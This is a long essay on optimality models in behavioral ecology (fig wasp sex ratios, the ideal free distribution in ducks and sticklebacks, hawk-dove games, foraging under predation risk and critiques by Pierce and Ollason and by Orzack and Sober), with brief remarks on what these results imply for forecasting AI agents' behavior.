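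Selection should remove a faulty habit faster when the situation in which it does harm is common. Suppose a mother loses 2% of her reproductive success by laying the wrong sex ratio in one situation. If her lineage meets that situation in 90% of generations, the average loss is 1.8% per generation. If it meets the situation in only 1%, the average loss is 0.02%. Assuming these average losses stay constant, selection would take about 500 generations to reduce the habit from 99% of the population to 1% in the common case, and about 46,000 in the rare one.

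Rare situations also provide fewer broods to measure, so chance could account for some of the larger deviations from the predictions. Even so, Herre's finding is probably the most useful in this literature for forecasting the behavior of other kinds of agents. Wasps in a crowded fig faced clear incentives whether or not crowding was common in their species, but species differed in how often selection had acted on their ancestors in crowded figs. Knowing the current payoffs was therefore not enough to predict how closely a wasp would match the best response to them.

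The size of the penalty for a wrong sex ratio also matters. A lone mother who has 10% sons instead of 50% produces 90 mated daughters per 100 eggs instead of 50, a gain of 80%. Fine adjustments add far less. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that for one of two foundresses laying 210 eggs each, the best number of sons is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the best result. The theory is most reliable when it predicts a strong bias toward daughters, because a mother without that bias would produce far fewer mated daughters.

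### The phenotypic gambit

None of these forecasts used information about genes or nervous systems. In 1984, the biologist Alan Grafen named this approach the phenotypic gambit, after "phenotype", an organism's observable traits. Researchers proceed as if each possible behavior had its own simple gene and the gene for the most successful behavior had spread. The real genetics are almost certainly more complicated, but they bet that the complications won't change the outcome much. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, trace this confidence to the idea that selection will overcome genetic or developmental constraints on a trait that matters enough to evolutionary success.

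The gambit also applies to psychology. The marginal value theorem describes the best time to leave a food patch. Stephens warns against assuming that an animal finds this time by measuring its rate of gain and comparing it with an average. A bird might get close to it with a much cruder rule, such as leaving after a few seconds without food.

A crude rule can be successful. Fig wasp foundresses, for example, tend to lay most of their male eggs first. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) used ether to kill some foundresses of five species after they had laid for an hour. Between 66% and 70% of these foundresses' offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for foundresses that laid for their whole lives.

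Suppose a fig wasp lays 20 male eggs and then only female ones. If she is alone in a fig and lays 200 eggs, 10% are male. If a second mother interferes and she lays only 80, 25% are male. That is the proportion Hamilton's formula gives for two mothers, so she matches the optimum without counting her rivals.

That isn't the whole explanation, because some wasps do respond to the presence of other females. In two species, researchers put a female in a fig with others that couldn't produce offspring, and she laid more sons than she would have alone. Greeff and Kjellberg estimate that about half the species studied respond this way. In *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, Greeff and Newman (2010) found that a model in which foundresses knew both their own and the other female's clutch size explained the data 36 times better than one in which they knew only their own. The wasps still laid too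 few sons in large clutches, but the typical loss of fitness was only about 1%.

Which mechanism the wasps use may not matter for predicting sex ratios in ordinary figs, but it does in unusual ones. If a fig had enough room for two foundresses to lay 200 eggs each without interference, wasps that relied entirely on laying sons first would both have 10% sons, while the formula would still predict 25%. The gambit works best under the conditions that shaped the rule, which is another reason to expect the pattern Herre found.

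### What the successful forecasts had in common

In each case, researchers could measure the currency, such as food per second or fertilizations per minute, and had good reason to connect it with reproduction. The animal made a single choice, such as how long to stay or what share of its eggs should be sons, and researchers could measure most of the constraints on that choice. The choice also resembled one its ancestors had faced many times. Great tits feeding from an artificial conveyor belt, for example, still had to decide whether to stop for a poor meal when a better one might be close.

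The models also predicted the direction of a change better than its size, and later reviews found few close numerical fits. Direction is easier to predict because many different goals and rules lead to the same direction. For example, birds might stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away whether they maximize energy per second, minimize their risk of starving, or just tend to leave when food gets scarce.

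The forecasters' task was also easier because they could assume that every animal in a test had much the same goals, since selection had favored survival and reproduction in all of its ancestors. The experiments therefore compared different environments without comparing animals that had different values in the same environment. They show that an observer who knows the currency can often predict behavior from incentives, but they don't show that incentives would override a difference in values.

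For an AI agent told to maximize profit, profit is a plausible currency, but training may have given the agent others. An agent that refuses to lie to suppliers might still maximize profit among the honest options. An optimality model could predict its behavior by treating the refusal as a constraint, just as Cowie's calculation included the energy a great tit uses in flight. But the forecaster would already have to know how training had limited the agent's choices.

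## Whether animals competing for food behave alike

The three views of AI agents disagree about whether individuals that start out different become more alike as competition gets stronger. Ecologists have watched animals compete for food and found evidence for both answers.

### How many animals go where

An animal choosing between two patches of food has to account for its rivals, which the marginal value theorem leaves out. In 1970 the ecologists Fretwell and Lucas described how competitors should divide themselves between patches, a pattern they called the ideal free distribution. The animals are "ideal" because they know how good each patch is, and "free" because no rival can keep them out.

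Suppose twelve foragers share two patches, one supplying 24 items of food per minute and the other 12. If six go to each, those at the richer patch get 4 items each and the rest get 2, so some of the rest should move. With eight at the richer patch and four at the poorer, the animals are divided in the same 2:1 ratio as the food, and each gets 3. An animal that then left the richer patch would get a fifth of 12 items, or 2.4, and one that left the poorer patch would get a ninth of 24, or about 2.7. *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution* explains that this split is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, because no animal gains by moving.

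The biologist Manfred Milinski tested this in 1979 with three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that he fed with water fleas at two places. *A systematic error in tests of ideal free theory* (Earn and Johnstone, 1997) lists his averages. When one place supplied twice as much food as the other, it held 1.70 times as many fish. When it supplied five times as much, it held 4.36 times as many. Both ratios were slightly below the predicted ones.

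Harper (1982), in *Competitive Foraging in Mallards*, ran the same kind of test with 33 wild ducks on a lake in Cambridge. Two people threw bread onto fixed points 20 meters apart, with twice as much going to one point as to the other. The theory predicts 22 ducks at the richer point and 11 at the poorer. After about 80 seconds, the average number at the poorer point no longer differed significantly from 11, and single trials settled between 8 and 13.

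Few ducks had eaten anything by then, so they can't have compared the two points by sampling the bread at each. They seem to have relied on how often bread hit the water. When the throwers kept the same rhythm at both points but made the pieces at one point twice as heavy, the ducks first split evenly and took more than six minutes to reach the predicted numbers. A forecast based only on the weight of the bread would have been wrong for most of that time.

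### Too few at the richer patch

Milinski's small shortfall is common. Kennedy (1992), in *The ideal free distribution*, reanalyzed the published tests and found that animals were consistently less concentrated than their food. Kennedy and Russell Gray argued this in a 1993 review, and ecologists call the pattern undermatching. They measure it by comparing two patches and dividing the logarithm of the ratio of animals by the logarithm of the ratio of food. The result is 1 if the animals match the food perfectly and 0 if they ignore the difference between patches. Milinski's test with twice as much food at one place scores 0.77.

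Animals may spread themselves too evenly because they can't tell which patch is better. In Kennedy's simulations, small limits on perception caused large departures from the ideal free distribution. Interference is another possible explanation. If squabbling wasted 6 of the 24 items at the richer patch, eight foragers there would get only 2.25 each, and one of them could do better by moving. But in Kennedy's experiments with mallards, the ducks seemed to treat fights as a sign of good food and to be attracted to them. A longer journey between the feeding sites also increased the departures.

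Milinski replied to the review in 1994, arguing that the theory predicts more than a match between animals and food. Krivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008) call the debate heated and note that strong support for the theory had since come from a natural setting.

Earn and Johnstone raised the more basic objection that researchers had compared the wrong averages. Suppose the two patches yield 36 and 12 items during half of the counts of the animals, and 12 each during the other half. Twelve ideal foragers would split 9 to 3 and then 6 to 6, matching the food perfectly each time. Their average numbers would be 7.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 1.67, while the average food supply would be 24 and 12, a ratio of 2. The animals would therefore appear to undermatch even though they matched the food supply at every count.

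This error is real but explains only part of the pattern. Earn and Johnstone estimated how much undermatching such variation should produce in 15 experiments. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the observed values, but by their figures, variation accounts for more than half of the shortfall in only 6 of the 15.

The errors are also small in practice. In the eight experiments where one patch supplied twice as much food as the other, the richer patch attracted between 58% and 66% of the animals, compared with the predicted 67%. That is a good forecast for a model whose only information about the animals is that they want food.

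### Which animals go where

The theory predicts only how many animals will feed at each patch. If it predicts that eight of twelve foragers will go to the richer patch, there are 495 ways to choose those eight, and all of them fit the prediction equally well. The theory also assumes that every animal eats the same amount, so Harper checked whether the ducks did.

Competition did not make Harper's ducks behave alike, even though their numbers at the two feeding points looked like those of equal competitors. Harper could recognize 24 of the 33 ducks on sight. In trials with a single feeding point, six of these, or 18% of the flock, took 59% of the bread. None of the other recognizable ducks took more than 3%. The same six also ranked highest in aggressive encounters away from food.

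An example shows how both can be true. Suppose six of the twelve foragers are strong and eat twice as fast as the six weak ones when they share a patch. No forager gains by moving if those at the richer patch have two-thirds of the group's total eating power, and four arrangements satisfy this.

| At the richer patch | At the poorer patch | Numbers | Ways to choose the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
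| 6 strong | 6 weak | 6 and 6 | 1 |
| 5 strong, 2 weak | 1 strong, 4 weak | 7 and 5 | 90 |
| 4 strong, 4 weak | 2 strong, 2 weak | 8 and 4 | 225 |
| 3 strong, 6 weak | 3 strong | 9 and 3 | 20 |

If all 336 possibilities are equally likely, the animals will split 8 and 4 about two-thirds of the time, the same split as if they were equal. The richer patch averages 7.8 animals, so unequal competitors also produce slight undermatching. *Movement between patches, unequal competitors and the ideal free distribution* reaches a similar result with a model of how animals move, and argues that researchers who reported an ideal free distribution of equals had seen unequal competitors. Given how unequal Harper's ducks were, this is probably the best explanation of why the theory predicts so well.

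Knowing where particular ducks were feeding could improve even the forecast of numbers. In December, four of the six dominant birds usually fed together. The poorer point had an average of 9.3 ducks when those four were there and 14.0 when they were at the richer point. The theory predicted 11 in both cases. Harper tried counting each dominant bird as 2.2 ordinary ones, but this didn't improve the fit.

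Some versions of the theory are meant to predict which animals go where. This requires information about the competitors as well as the food. *Competition for Food in Swans* describes a test in which adult and younger swans chose between two patches of bread, one concentrated in a small area. The researchers expected the age groups to differ in how well they competed at each patch.

Biologists use the term animal personality for lasting differences between individuals in traits such as boldness and aggression. Harper's ducks fit this description, since in 53 trials with two feeding points, only seven birds ever ate the most at the point where Harper was recording, and one of those did so only once. It is unclear whether personality also helps explain undermatching. DiNuzzo and Griffen tested the idea in a simulation, but Netz, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *Details matter when modelling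 the effects of animal personality*, found technical faults in the model that they say led to wrong conclusions.

### Why fighters don't take over

If aggressive ducks eat so much more, why aren't the others aggressive too? A game that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 offers an answer. Two animals of one species meet over a prize worth *V*. A "hawk" fights for it, and a "dove" threatens but retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks fight until one is injured. The winner gains *V* and the injured hawk loses *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets *V* and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get *V* ÷ 2 each on average.

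If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, the two tactics earn the same when

*p*(*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 + (1 − *p*)*V* = (1 − *p*)*V* ÷ 2

which simplifies to *p* = *V* ÷ *C*. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 5, the stable share of hawks is 40%.

| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare, but worse when hawks are common and often meet each other. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a trait depends on how common it is. The competition keeps both kinds of behavior in the population. Every animal would earn more in a population of only doves, 1 instead of 0.6, but a single hawk could invade that population.

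In this game, stronger competition can also remove variety in behavior. If food becomes so scarce that the prize is worth 4, the stable share of hawks rises to 80%. Two animals picked at random would then behave differently 32% of the time, down from 48%. Once the value of the prize is at least as great as the harm from an injury, every animal should fight.

A stable share of 40% hawks could mean that 40% of the animals always fight, or that every animal fights in 40% of its encounters. The model is consistent with both. The difference matters to a forecaster because knowing which animal is which helps predict behavior only in the first case.

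Males competing for the same females can keep behaving in different ways. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California come in three forms with different throat colors. Orange-throated males are aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories. Blue-throated males hold small territories and guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males out. Each form does well when the one it beats is common, so over several years each became the most common in turn and none disappeared.

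### Scarcity can bring out differences

Frequency-dependent selection explains how differences can survive competition. A stickleback experiment that Richard Svanbäck and Daniel Bolnick published in 2007 suggests that competition can also increase those differences. Araújo, Guimarães and colleagues (2008) describe the experiment and reanalyze its results in *Network analysis reveals contrasting effects of intraspecific competition*. Svanbäck and Bolnick built five pairs of net enclosures in a Canadian lake. They put 30 wild fish, close to the natural density, in one enclosure of each pair and 90 in the other. After 14 days they examined what the fish had eaten.

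The prey model that researchers tested on great tits implies that each crowded fish should accept more kinds of food as the best kind runs short. The crowded populations did eat a wider range of prey, but the typical fish did not. Instead, diets varied more from fish to fish. Two weeks is too short for evolution, so this variation mostly came from survivors responding to scarcity in different ways.

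Hidden differences in preference could explain this. Suppose two fish both like prey A best. While A is plentiful, their diets are identical, and an observer would have no reason to think the fish differ. When A runs out, one turns to B and the other to C. But if one fish ranks the prey A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, they eat different prey in times of plenty and may both turn to B when their favorites run short. Scarcity can therefore make animals of the same kind more alike or less alike, depending on their second choices.

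Araújo and colleagues found that some crowded fish had stopped eating the original prey while others still specialized on it. They measured how far each population had divided into groups with similar diets, on a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (complete separation). The average was 0.31 in the less crowded enclosures and 0.47 in the more crowded ones. With only five pairs of enclosures, that difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the crowded fish were significantly more grouped than fish free in the lake. The researchers suggest that the fish differ in body shape, which affects what they can catch efficiently, and can't easily search for old and new prey at once.

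Selection may reinforce such differences. In *Can Intraspecific Competition Drive Disruptive Selection?*, Bolnick (2004) moved sticklebacks between paired enclosures in five lakes to make one of each pair more crowded. Disruptive selection, in which animals with extreme traits do better than those with intermediate ones, was consistently stronger in the crowded enclosures. Bolnick measured success indirectly, so this is weaker evidence than a count of offspring would be.

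Competition can also make species diverge, which biologists call character displacement. On a small Galápagos island, Peter and Rosemary Grant followed medium ground finches through two severe droughts. In 1977 the birds with larger beaks survived better, because they could crack the big, hard seeds that were left. By the drought of 2003 and 2004, a larger species had settled on the island and was eating those seeds. This time the medium ground finches with smaller beaks survived better, and the two species became less alike. A forecaster who knew only that food was short could not have predicted whether beaks would get larger or smaller.

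### Scarcity can also narrow behavior

*Intraspecific competition reduces niche width in experimental populations* (Parent, Agashe and Bolnick, 2014) reports the opposite result in red flour beetles. The beetles' ancestors had lived on wheat flour for more than 250 generations, and corn flour was new to them. The researchers first measured how well beetles did on fixed diets. Beetles did best on a mixture of the two flours, and the best mixture contained more corn when they were crowded. The researchers then let populations of 20 to 200 beetles choose between the flours and used the carbon in their bodies to work out what they had eaten.

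The more crowded the beetles were, the more they kept to wheat, even though corn was now the better choice. Competition made them more alike because they fell back on an old habit. Someone who knew only the beetles' history might have guessed this, whereas a forecast based on perfect measurements of the payoffs would have predicted more corn. Convergence under competition is therefore not proof that incentives determine behavior.

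In *Does intraspecific competition promote variation?*, Jones and Post (2016) assessed more than 1,500 studies to look for a general pattern in fish, but only ten had the data they needed. Competition widened the population's diet in five and narrowed it in the other five, so the average effect was close to zero. In the studies that also had data on individual diets, the differences between those diets tended to grow or shrink with the population's range of food.

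How badly the fish depleted their prey explained much of the disagreement. Jones and Post measured the variety of a diet with an index that equals 1 if the animals eat a single food and 2 if they eat two foods equally. At first a population eats only its favorite prey, for a score of 1. As the favorite becomes scarce, it might make up half the diet and a second food the other half, for a score of 2. If the fish then nearly wipe out the favorite and it falls to 10% of their diet, the score drops back to 1.2. Diets narrowed most in species that have a heavy effect on their prey, such as largemouth bass. The evidence that variety rises and then falls is only suggestive, because such a curve fitted the data just slightly better than a straight line.

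### What decides between them

Animals competing for food can diverge in diet only if there is more than one good food source. Bolnick and Ballare (2020), in *Resource diversity promotes among-individual diet variation, but not genomic diversity*, compared sticklebacks from lakes of very different sizes on Vancouver Island. The fish eat mostly prey from the lake bed in small lakes and mostly plankton from open water in large ones. Medium-sized lakes offer a fairly even mixture, and individual diets differed most there. Genetic diversity was greatest in the largest lakes, so it doesn't seem to explain the differences in diet. The comparison can't show how much of the variation in diet was inherited and how much was learned.

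*Field and experimental evidence that competition and ecological opportunity promote resource polymorphism* (2010) concludes, from work on spadefoot toads, that distinct feeding types may need both competition and a variety of food. An animal with rivals for the best food has a reason to switch, but it needs another food to switch to.

Animals' choices also depend on whether an option becomes less rewarding as more animals choose it. A crowded patch of bread does, which is why the ducks spread out. But company can also make a place more attractive. *Exploring dairy heifers' consistency in social motivation* describes tests in which three young cows could feed from two sides, one with twice the food. They formed the ideal split of two and one only 25% of the time, and all fed on the same side 37% of the time. Some trios never split up. If each arrival makes a place more attractive, all the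 animals may end up doing the same thing even when a good alternative is available.

These conditions also affect how much a value disadvantages its holder. When hawks make up 40% of the population in the example above, a dove earns as much as a hawk. An agent trained to be a dove would then have a competitive cost *s* of zero and would not need to imitate the hawks to survive. But hawks would earn more whenever doves made up over 60% of the population. Competition would therefore preserve the doves' restraint in some agents while preventing it from spreading to all of them.

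## Where optimality models failed and why

Dung flies and fig wasps are among the best cases for optimality models, so a forecaster who judged the method by them alone would expect too much of it. Two reviews from 2001, one of the patch model and one of the prey model, covered a wider range of tests.

### Most animals stay too long

*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) compiled 26 studies that compared the length of animals' stays with a numerical prediction.

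| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Matched the prediction | 3 |
| Usually stayed too long | 19 |
| Usually left too early | 2 |
| Erred about equally in both directions | 2 |

Animals left patches later than the model predicts in 19 of the 21 studies with a clear direction. If early and late departures were equally likely, the chance of at least 19 late results would be about 1 in 9,000, so the model must leave out something that keeps animals in patches. Seven more studies also conflicted with the theorem, though Nonacs couldn't tell whether the animals left early or late. In one of these, tree sparrows spent the same average time in patches of every quality.

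A score of 3 out of 26 slightly understates how well the models did, because some of the misses were tiny. Queen bumblebees left flowers slightly early, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and ruddy ducks came close to the prediction. Bluegill sunfish stayed 4% to 157% longer than predicted on average, depending on the conditions. Cowie's great tits are listed as overstaying, even though their average stays fitted the theory well. Parker's dung flies are one of the two cases of leaving early.

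Even so, as Nonacs acknowledges, many studies found that animals prefer richer patches and stay longer in them, as the theory predicts.

### Prey that run away

Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of the prey model and found that it did worse on mobile prey than on prey that can't escape, such as seeds or mussels. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* describes the two explanations they proposed.

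One reason optimality models failed is that researchers often time how long a predator takes to eat its prey but leave out the chase. Suppose a fast fish gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, while a slow one gives 6 units and takes 4 seconds. The fast fish looks more profitable, at 2 units per second against 1.5. But if catching it takes a 10-second chase, its profitability drops to about 0.7 and the predator should prefer the slow one.

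The other explanation is that a predator's diet may depend more on how easily it catches each kind of prey than on which kind it chooses to attack. If a pike attacks slow and fast fish equally often but catches 80% of the slow ones and 20% of the fast ones, it will eat four times as many slow fish, and an observer who looked only at its stomach contents could mistake this for a preference.

Some of the better results for optimality models come from predators of stationary prey. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic experiment in which shore crabs with an unlimited supply of mussels chose sizes close to the predicted optimum. As mussels of those sizes ran out, the crabs accepted larger and smaller ones. But a crab in a laboratory tank faces few of the constraints it would face in the sea, so these results may show only what crabs can do under ideal conditions.

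*Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* argues that cicadas, though they can fly, are in effect immobile prey for the large wasps that hunt them, because they rely on camouflage and the wasps can easily outmaneuver them in flight. Evidence from several wasp populations suggests that the wasps choose cicadas by size, as the theory predicts.

Optimality models can fail even when prey are immobile. Berec and colleagues repeated the conveyor-belt experiment with great tits, and in 77% of cases the birds' treatment of poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from attacking every item.

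### Energy was not all that mattered

A model can fail by assuming the wrong currency. The marginal value theorem usually assumes that an animal maximizes its rate of energy gain, but an animal that eats quickly and dies young may leave few offspring. Nonacs used a simulation to see what difference predators could make.

Each simulated forager used 1 unit of energy per time step, gained 5 from each prey item and starved if its reserves reached zero. Some patches hid an ambush predator. The longer a forager had been in a patch without meeting one, the safer the patch probably was. The risk of death started at 10% per step and fell by about 18% with each further step, and moving to a new patch added a 5% risk.

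With these figures, a forager that stays in one patch for ten steps has a 61% chance of surviving them. If it moves to a new patch after five steps, its chance falls to 46%, because it has given up a place that was probably safe. Leaving when food runs low can therefore be a mistake even if the next patch is full.

Nonacs calculated the best decision for every combination of energy reserves, remaining food and current danger, then compared it with the rule of maximizing energy gain. When conditions resembled the theorem's assumptions, the energy rule achieved 98% of the best possible survival score. With hidden predators, it achieved 21%. It did better for parents collecting food for their young, at 78%, because the food they give their young counts even if the parents die soon afterwards.

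How a predator hunts can matter more than how dangerous it is. Nonacs gives the hypothetical example of desert rodents that fear either rattlesnakes or owls. A rodent should move between patches less often to avoid a snake lying in wait, but spend less time feeding and more time in a refuge to avoid an owl that searches everywhere.

This simulation shows only that danger could explain the long stays. Most of the 26 studies took place in laboratories, aviaries or other enclosures, presumably without predators. If danger is the reason, the animals must have kept habits that suited more dangerous places.

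There is more direct evidence that animals give up food for safety. *The Many Faces of Fear* reports that young bluegill sunfish avoid largemouth bass by leaving open water for shallow areas where the feeding is poorer. Grasshoppers that face spiders likewise move from nutritious grasses to less nutritious plants. One proposed rule is that an animal should choose the habitat with the lowest ratio of mortality to feeding rate.

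Suppose a young bluegill needs 600 units of food to reach a safe size. In open water it gains 10 units an hour and has a 0.4% chance of dying each hour, so it needs 60 hours and has a 79% chance of surviving. In the shallows it gains 6 units an hour with an hourly risk of 0.1%, so it needs 100 hours but has a 90% chance of surviving. A forecast based on energy alone would wrongly predict that the fish feeds in open water. Adding the risk of death may not be enough, since foragers that weighed both energy and risk in the simulation with hidden predators still achieved only 32% of the best survival score.

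The risk of starvation can also make the average rate of gain a poor currency. Thomas Caraco and colleagues studied this in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. Suppose a junco needs 10 seeds to survive the night. One tray always provides 8, and another provides 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both trays average 8 seeds, but the bird will die if it chooses the steady one and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If it needed only 6 seeds, the steady tray would be the safe choice. As this reasoning predicts, the juncos favored the steady option when it could meet their energy needs and the variable one when it couldn't.

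### What an animal can remember

A forecaster may have the right currency but overestimate what the animal knows. The patch model assumes that a bird knows the average travel time in its habitat. If all the patches are identical and only the travel times between them vary, the bird should stay equally long in each patch, however long its last trip took.

Starlings didn't do this in a 1990 experiment by Innes Cuthill and colleagues, one of the seven whose direction of error Nonacs couldn't determine. They stayed longer after a long trip than after a short one. They seemed to judge the habitat by their most recent journey. Pigeons in another experiment did the same.

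Relying only on the last trip may reduce a bird's intake very little. Suppose the bird in the earlier example, which takes 4 seconds to collect half the food in a patch, alternates between trips of 9 and 36 seconds. Its best policy is to stay for about 9.5 seconds every time. If it considered only its last trip, it would stay for 6 seconds after a short one and 12 after a long one, and its average intake would be only 2.6% lower.

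Anthony Janetos and Blaine Cole argued in *Imperfectly Optimal Animals* (1981) that simple rules can do nearly as well as the optimum. When they do, selection only weakly favors replacing them. Bernard Roitberg's work on fruit flies, which Nonacs summarizes, partly supports this. Roitberg modeled flies searching for fruit on which to lay eggs and compared "optimists", which overestimated how quickly they would find more, with "pessimists", which underestimated it. Both did nearly as well as flies with perfect information when their errors were small or moderate. When the errors were larger, the pessimists did worse, and Roitberg found that real flies behaved more like optimists.

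A rule that does well in one habitat can do badly in another. In the simulation, the energy rule fell from 98% to 21% only because the forager's surroundings changed. Many different rules can also survive because they do almost equally well, so a forecaster can't tell from payoffs alone which one an animal uses.

### Rules that misfire

One example is the parasitoid wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which sometimes adds eggs to a fly pupa that another female has used. John Werren's earlier results for this species followed the predicted pattern, but Steven Orzack's results in 1986 fitted it poorly and varied widely.

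*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) describes Orzack's proposed explanation for why the same species can behave sensibly in one pupa and badly in another. The second female to lay in a pupa may detect a chemical signal left by the first and respond, though not very precisely, by laying more sons. This works when the first brood is large, because the signal is strong. When the first brood is small, the signal is weak, and the second female may lay mostly daughters as if she were alone. Orzack still needed separate evidence for this mechanism.

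Even a rule that once worked nearly everywhere can fail if the environment changes faster than the animals evolve. Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarized light reflected off its surface. György Kriska and colleagues showed in 1998 that dry asphalt can polarize light even more strongly, which explains why mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Biologists call such a place an ecological trap, because a cue that once led animals to good habitat now leads them to bad habitat.

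Selection should eventually favor mayflies that avoid roads, but only if some already do and their offspring inherit the habit. If laying eggs on roads reduced a mayfly's success by 5%, and 1% of the population avoided them, the avoiders would need about 90 generations to reach half the population. Until then, a forecaster who knew which cues mayflies followed would predict where they laid their eggs better than one who knew which surfaces were good for eggs.

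Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, suggest that such a lag may be normal. The best behavior changes whenever the environment or the population's genes change, so animals may spend more time approaching an optimum than at one. Learning may not close the gap. Pierce and Ollason cite models in which an animal would need infinite time to learn the marginal value theorem's optimum. But an animal could get close enough for most purposes long before then, so this result is less damaging than it sounds.

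### Can an optimality model fail?

Biologists found each of these explanations after a prediction failed, which raises the suspicion that they can always find one. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint in 1979, arguing that biologists assumed nearly every trait was an adaptation and, when one story about its purpose failed, invented another. A trait can also spread by chance in a small population, or because selection favored something else that comes with it. According to teaching notes from UC Santa Cruz, Gould and Lewontin's account of how biologists work is a caricature, but it made the whole field look more closely at its methods.

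Pierce and Ollason took the objection much further, arguing that biologists can always find, in hindsight, some function that an animal's behavior serves perfectly. If a bird feeds more slowly than the model predicts, they can say it is really feeding while avoiding predators. Pierce and Ollason called this reasoning circular because nobody can know the right activity in advance.

They also objected to treating evolution as a designer with a problem to solve. The vertebrate eye had to be useful at every stage of its history, but not necessarily in the way it is useful now. An optimality model assumes that the function stayed the same while the organ improved. They also noted that tests that look for agreement with a model favor poor data, because a small, noisy sample is less likely to reveal a difference between the data and the model.

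The patch model shows how easily a model can be adjusted after its prediction fails. With 9 seconds of travel, the example above predicts that the bird will stay for 6 seconds. Suppose it stays for 9. A biologist could say that flying uses about 3 units more energy per second than searching, or that the bird behaves as if trips were two and a quarter times as long as they are. Either change makes the model fit almost perfectly, and the original observation can't show which is right.

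But the two explanations make different predictions about a 16-second trip. The bird should stay for 16 seconds if flying is that tiring, but for 12 if it misjudges trips. A biologist who specifies the explanations before moving the patches can find out that one or both are wrong, and could also measure the energy a bird uses in flight. Pierce and Ollason are therefore right about models that biologists adjust and never retest, but wrong to conclude that adjustment makes testing impossible.

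Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue of the journal *Oikos* with *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*. John Maynard Smith had already conceded part of the criticism in 1978. Pierce and Ollason report that he accepted that researchers have to assume optimality, and said they can instead test whether a behavior serves a particular function. Parker and Maynard Smith developed this in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). They argued that optimality models help biologists understand adaptations and the constraints on them, and aren't meant to prove that natural selection produces optimal solutions.

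A similar argument concerned satisficing, the idea that animals settle for an option that is good enough. In 1993 Nonacs and Dill answered a critic who had proposed it as an alternative to optimal foraging. They argued that optimality models generate competing hypotheses that researchers can test, whereas satisficing can't be refuted because its predictions aren't testable. That objection applies only if researchers leave the standard for "good enough" open, much like the complaint about leaving an optimality model's currency open.

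Parker and Maynard Smith's defense is good for biologists who want to understand a trait, but forecasters also need evidence that incentives determine what animals do. If researchers assume that an animal behaves optimally and use its behavior to work out what it maximizes, the model's fit to that behavior doesn't provide this evidence.

### A stricter test and a weaker claim

To test that larger claim, Orzack and Sober in 1994 distinguished three statements that a biologist might make about a trait. The first is that natural selection played some role in its evolution, the second is that selection was an important cause, and the third is that selection is enough to explain the trait and the trait is the best one available locally. They defined adaptationism as the view that the third statement is true of most traits above the molecular level.

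To support the third statement, a model has to predict numerical values as well as the direction of an effect, and it has to account for variation between individuals. Suppose a model predicts that 25% of every wasp's offspring will be sons. If half the wasps produce 10% sons and half produce 40%, the average matches the prediction, but the model fails because no individual wasp does. The model should also do at least as well as models that include other influences, such as genetics and chance.

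Potochnik thinks biologists seldom claim this much. Most use optimality models in what she calls the weak form, to represent how selection acted on a trait without denying that other things shaped it too. By that standard, Orzack's findings on wasps didn't discredit the sex-ratio model. He still thought it gave insight into the direction of selection, and he learned from its errors what else he needed to explain.

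She does accept some limits. A weak model still has to describe selection correctly, and it is little use if it ignores a constraint that drastically changes the result. In one of her examples, running on two legs might be better for kangaroos than leaping, but it wouldn't evolve if the early stages made a kangaroo worse at getting around. A model that left out this constraint could be right that running is better and still wrongly predict that kangaroos would evolve it.

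Potochnik's defense protects optimality models from most of the attack on adaptationism, but it is less useful for predicting behavior, since a weak model can succeed even if its forecasts are somewhat inaccurate. How much error is acceptable depends on the model's purpose. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, raised this question about using theories of feeding to build population models. He argued that if those models need precision, researchers should improve the theory of feeding before building on it.

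### When rivals and danger interact

The patch and prey models treat the animal's surroundings as fixed. In *Suboptimal foraging theory*, Railsback argues that there may be no optimal behavior to calculate when many different individuals affect each other's food and safety. The best choice for each depends on what the others will do, which of them will die and what the weather will be like.

He proposes that modelers use approximate decisions instead. Each simulated animal predicts that current conditions will continue, assumes that it will stick with one choice until a fixed date, and picks the choice that gives it the best prospects. Both assumptions are wrong, but the animal repeats the decision at every step, so it can correct itself as its surroundings change.

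Railsback tried this on a simple model with five patches and ten days. Patch 1 was a safe refuge with no food. Patch 2 offered a 20% daily chance of finding food and a 95% chance of surviving predators. These chances were 35% and 85% in patch 3, 35% and 75% in patch 4, and 50% and 60% in patch 5. An earlier study had already calculated the optimal choices for foragers that didn't affect each other, and in that case the approximate rule came very close to them. Most foragers began in patch 3 and moved somewhere safer unless they had been unlucky in finding food.

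When each catch reduced the next forager's chance of finding food in the same patch, some foragers began to use patch 4, although it was more dangerous than patch 3 and had no more food. In another version, foragers were safer in company because the predator had more animals to choose from. With 40 foragers in patch 3, the daily risk there fell from 15% to 5%, the same as in an empty patch 2. The foragers then gathered in patch 3, where there was more food. The same decision rule therefore led foragers to spread out in the first version and crowd together in the second.

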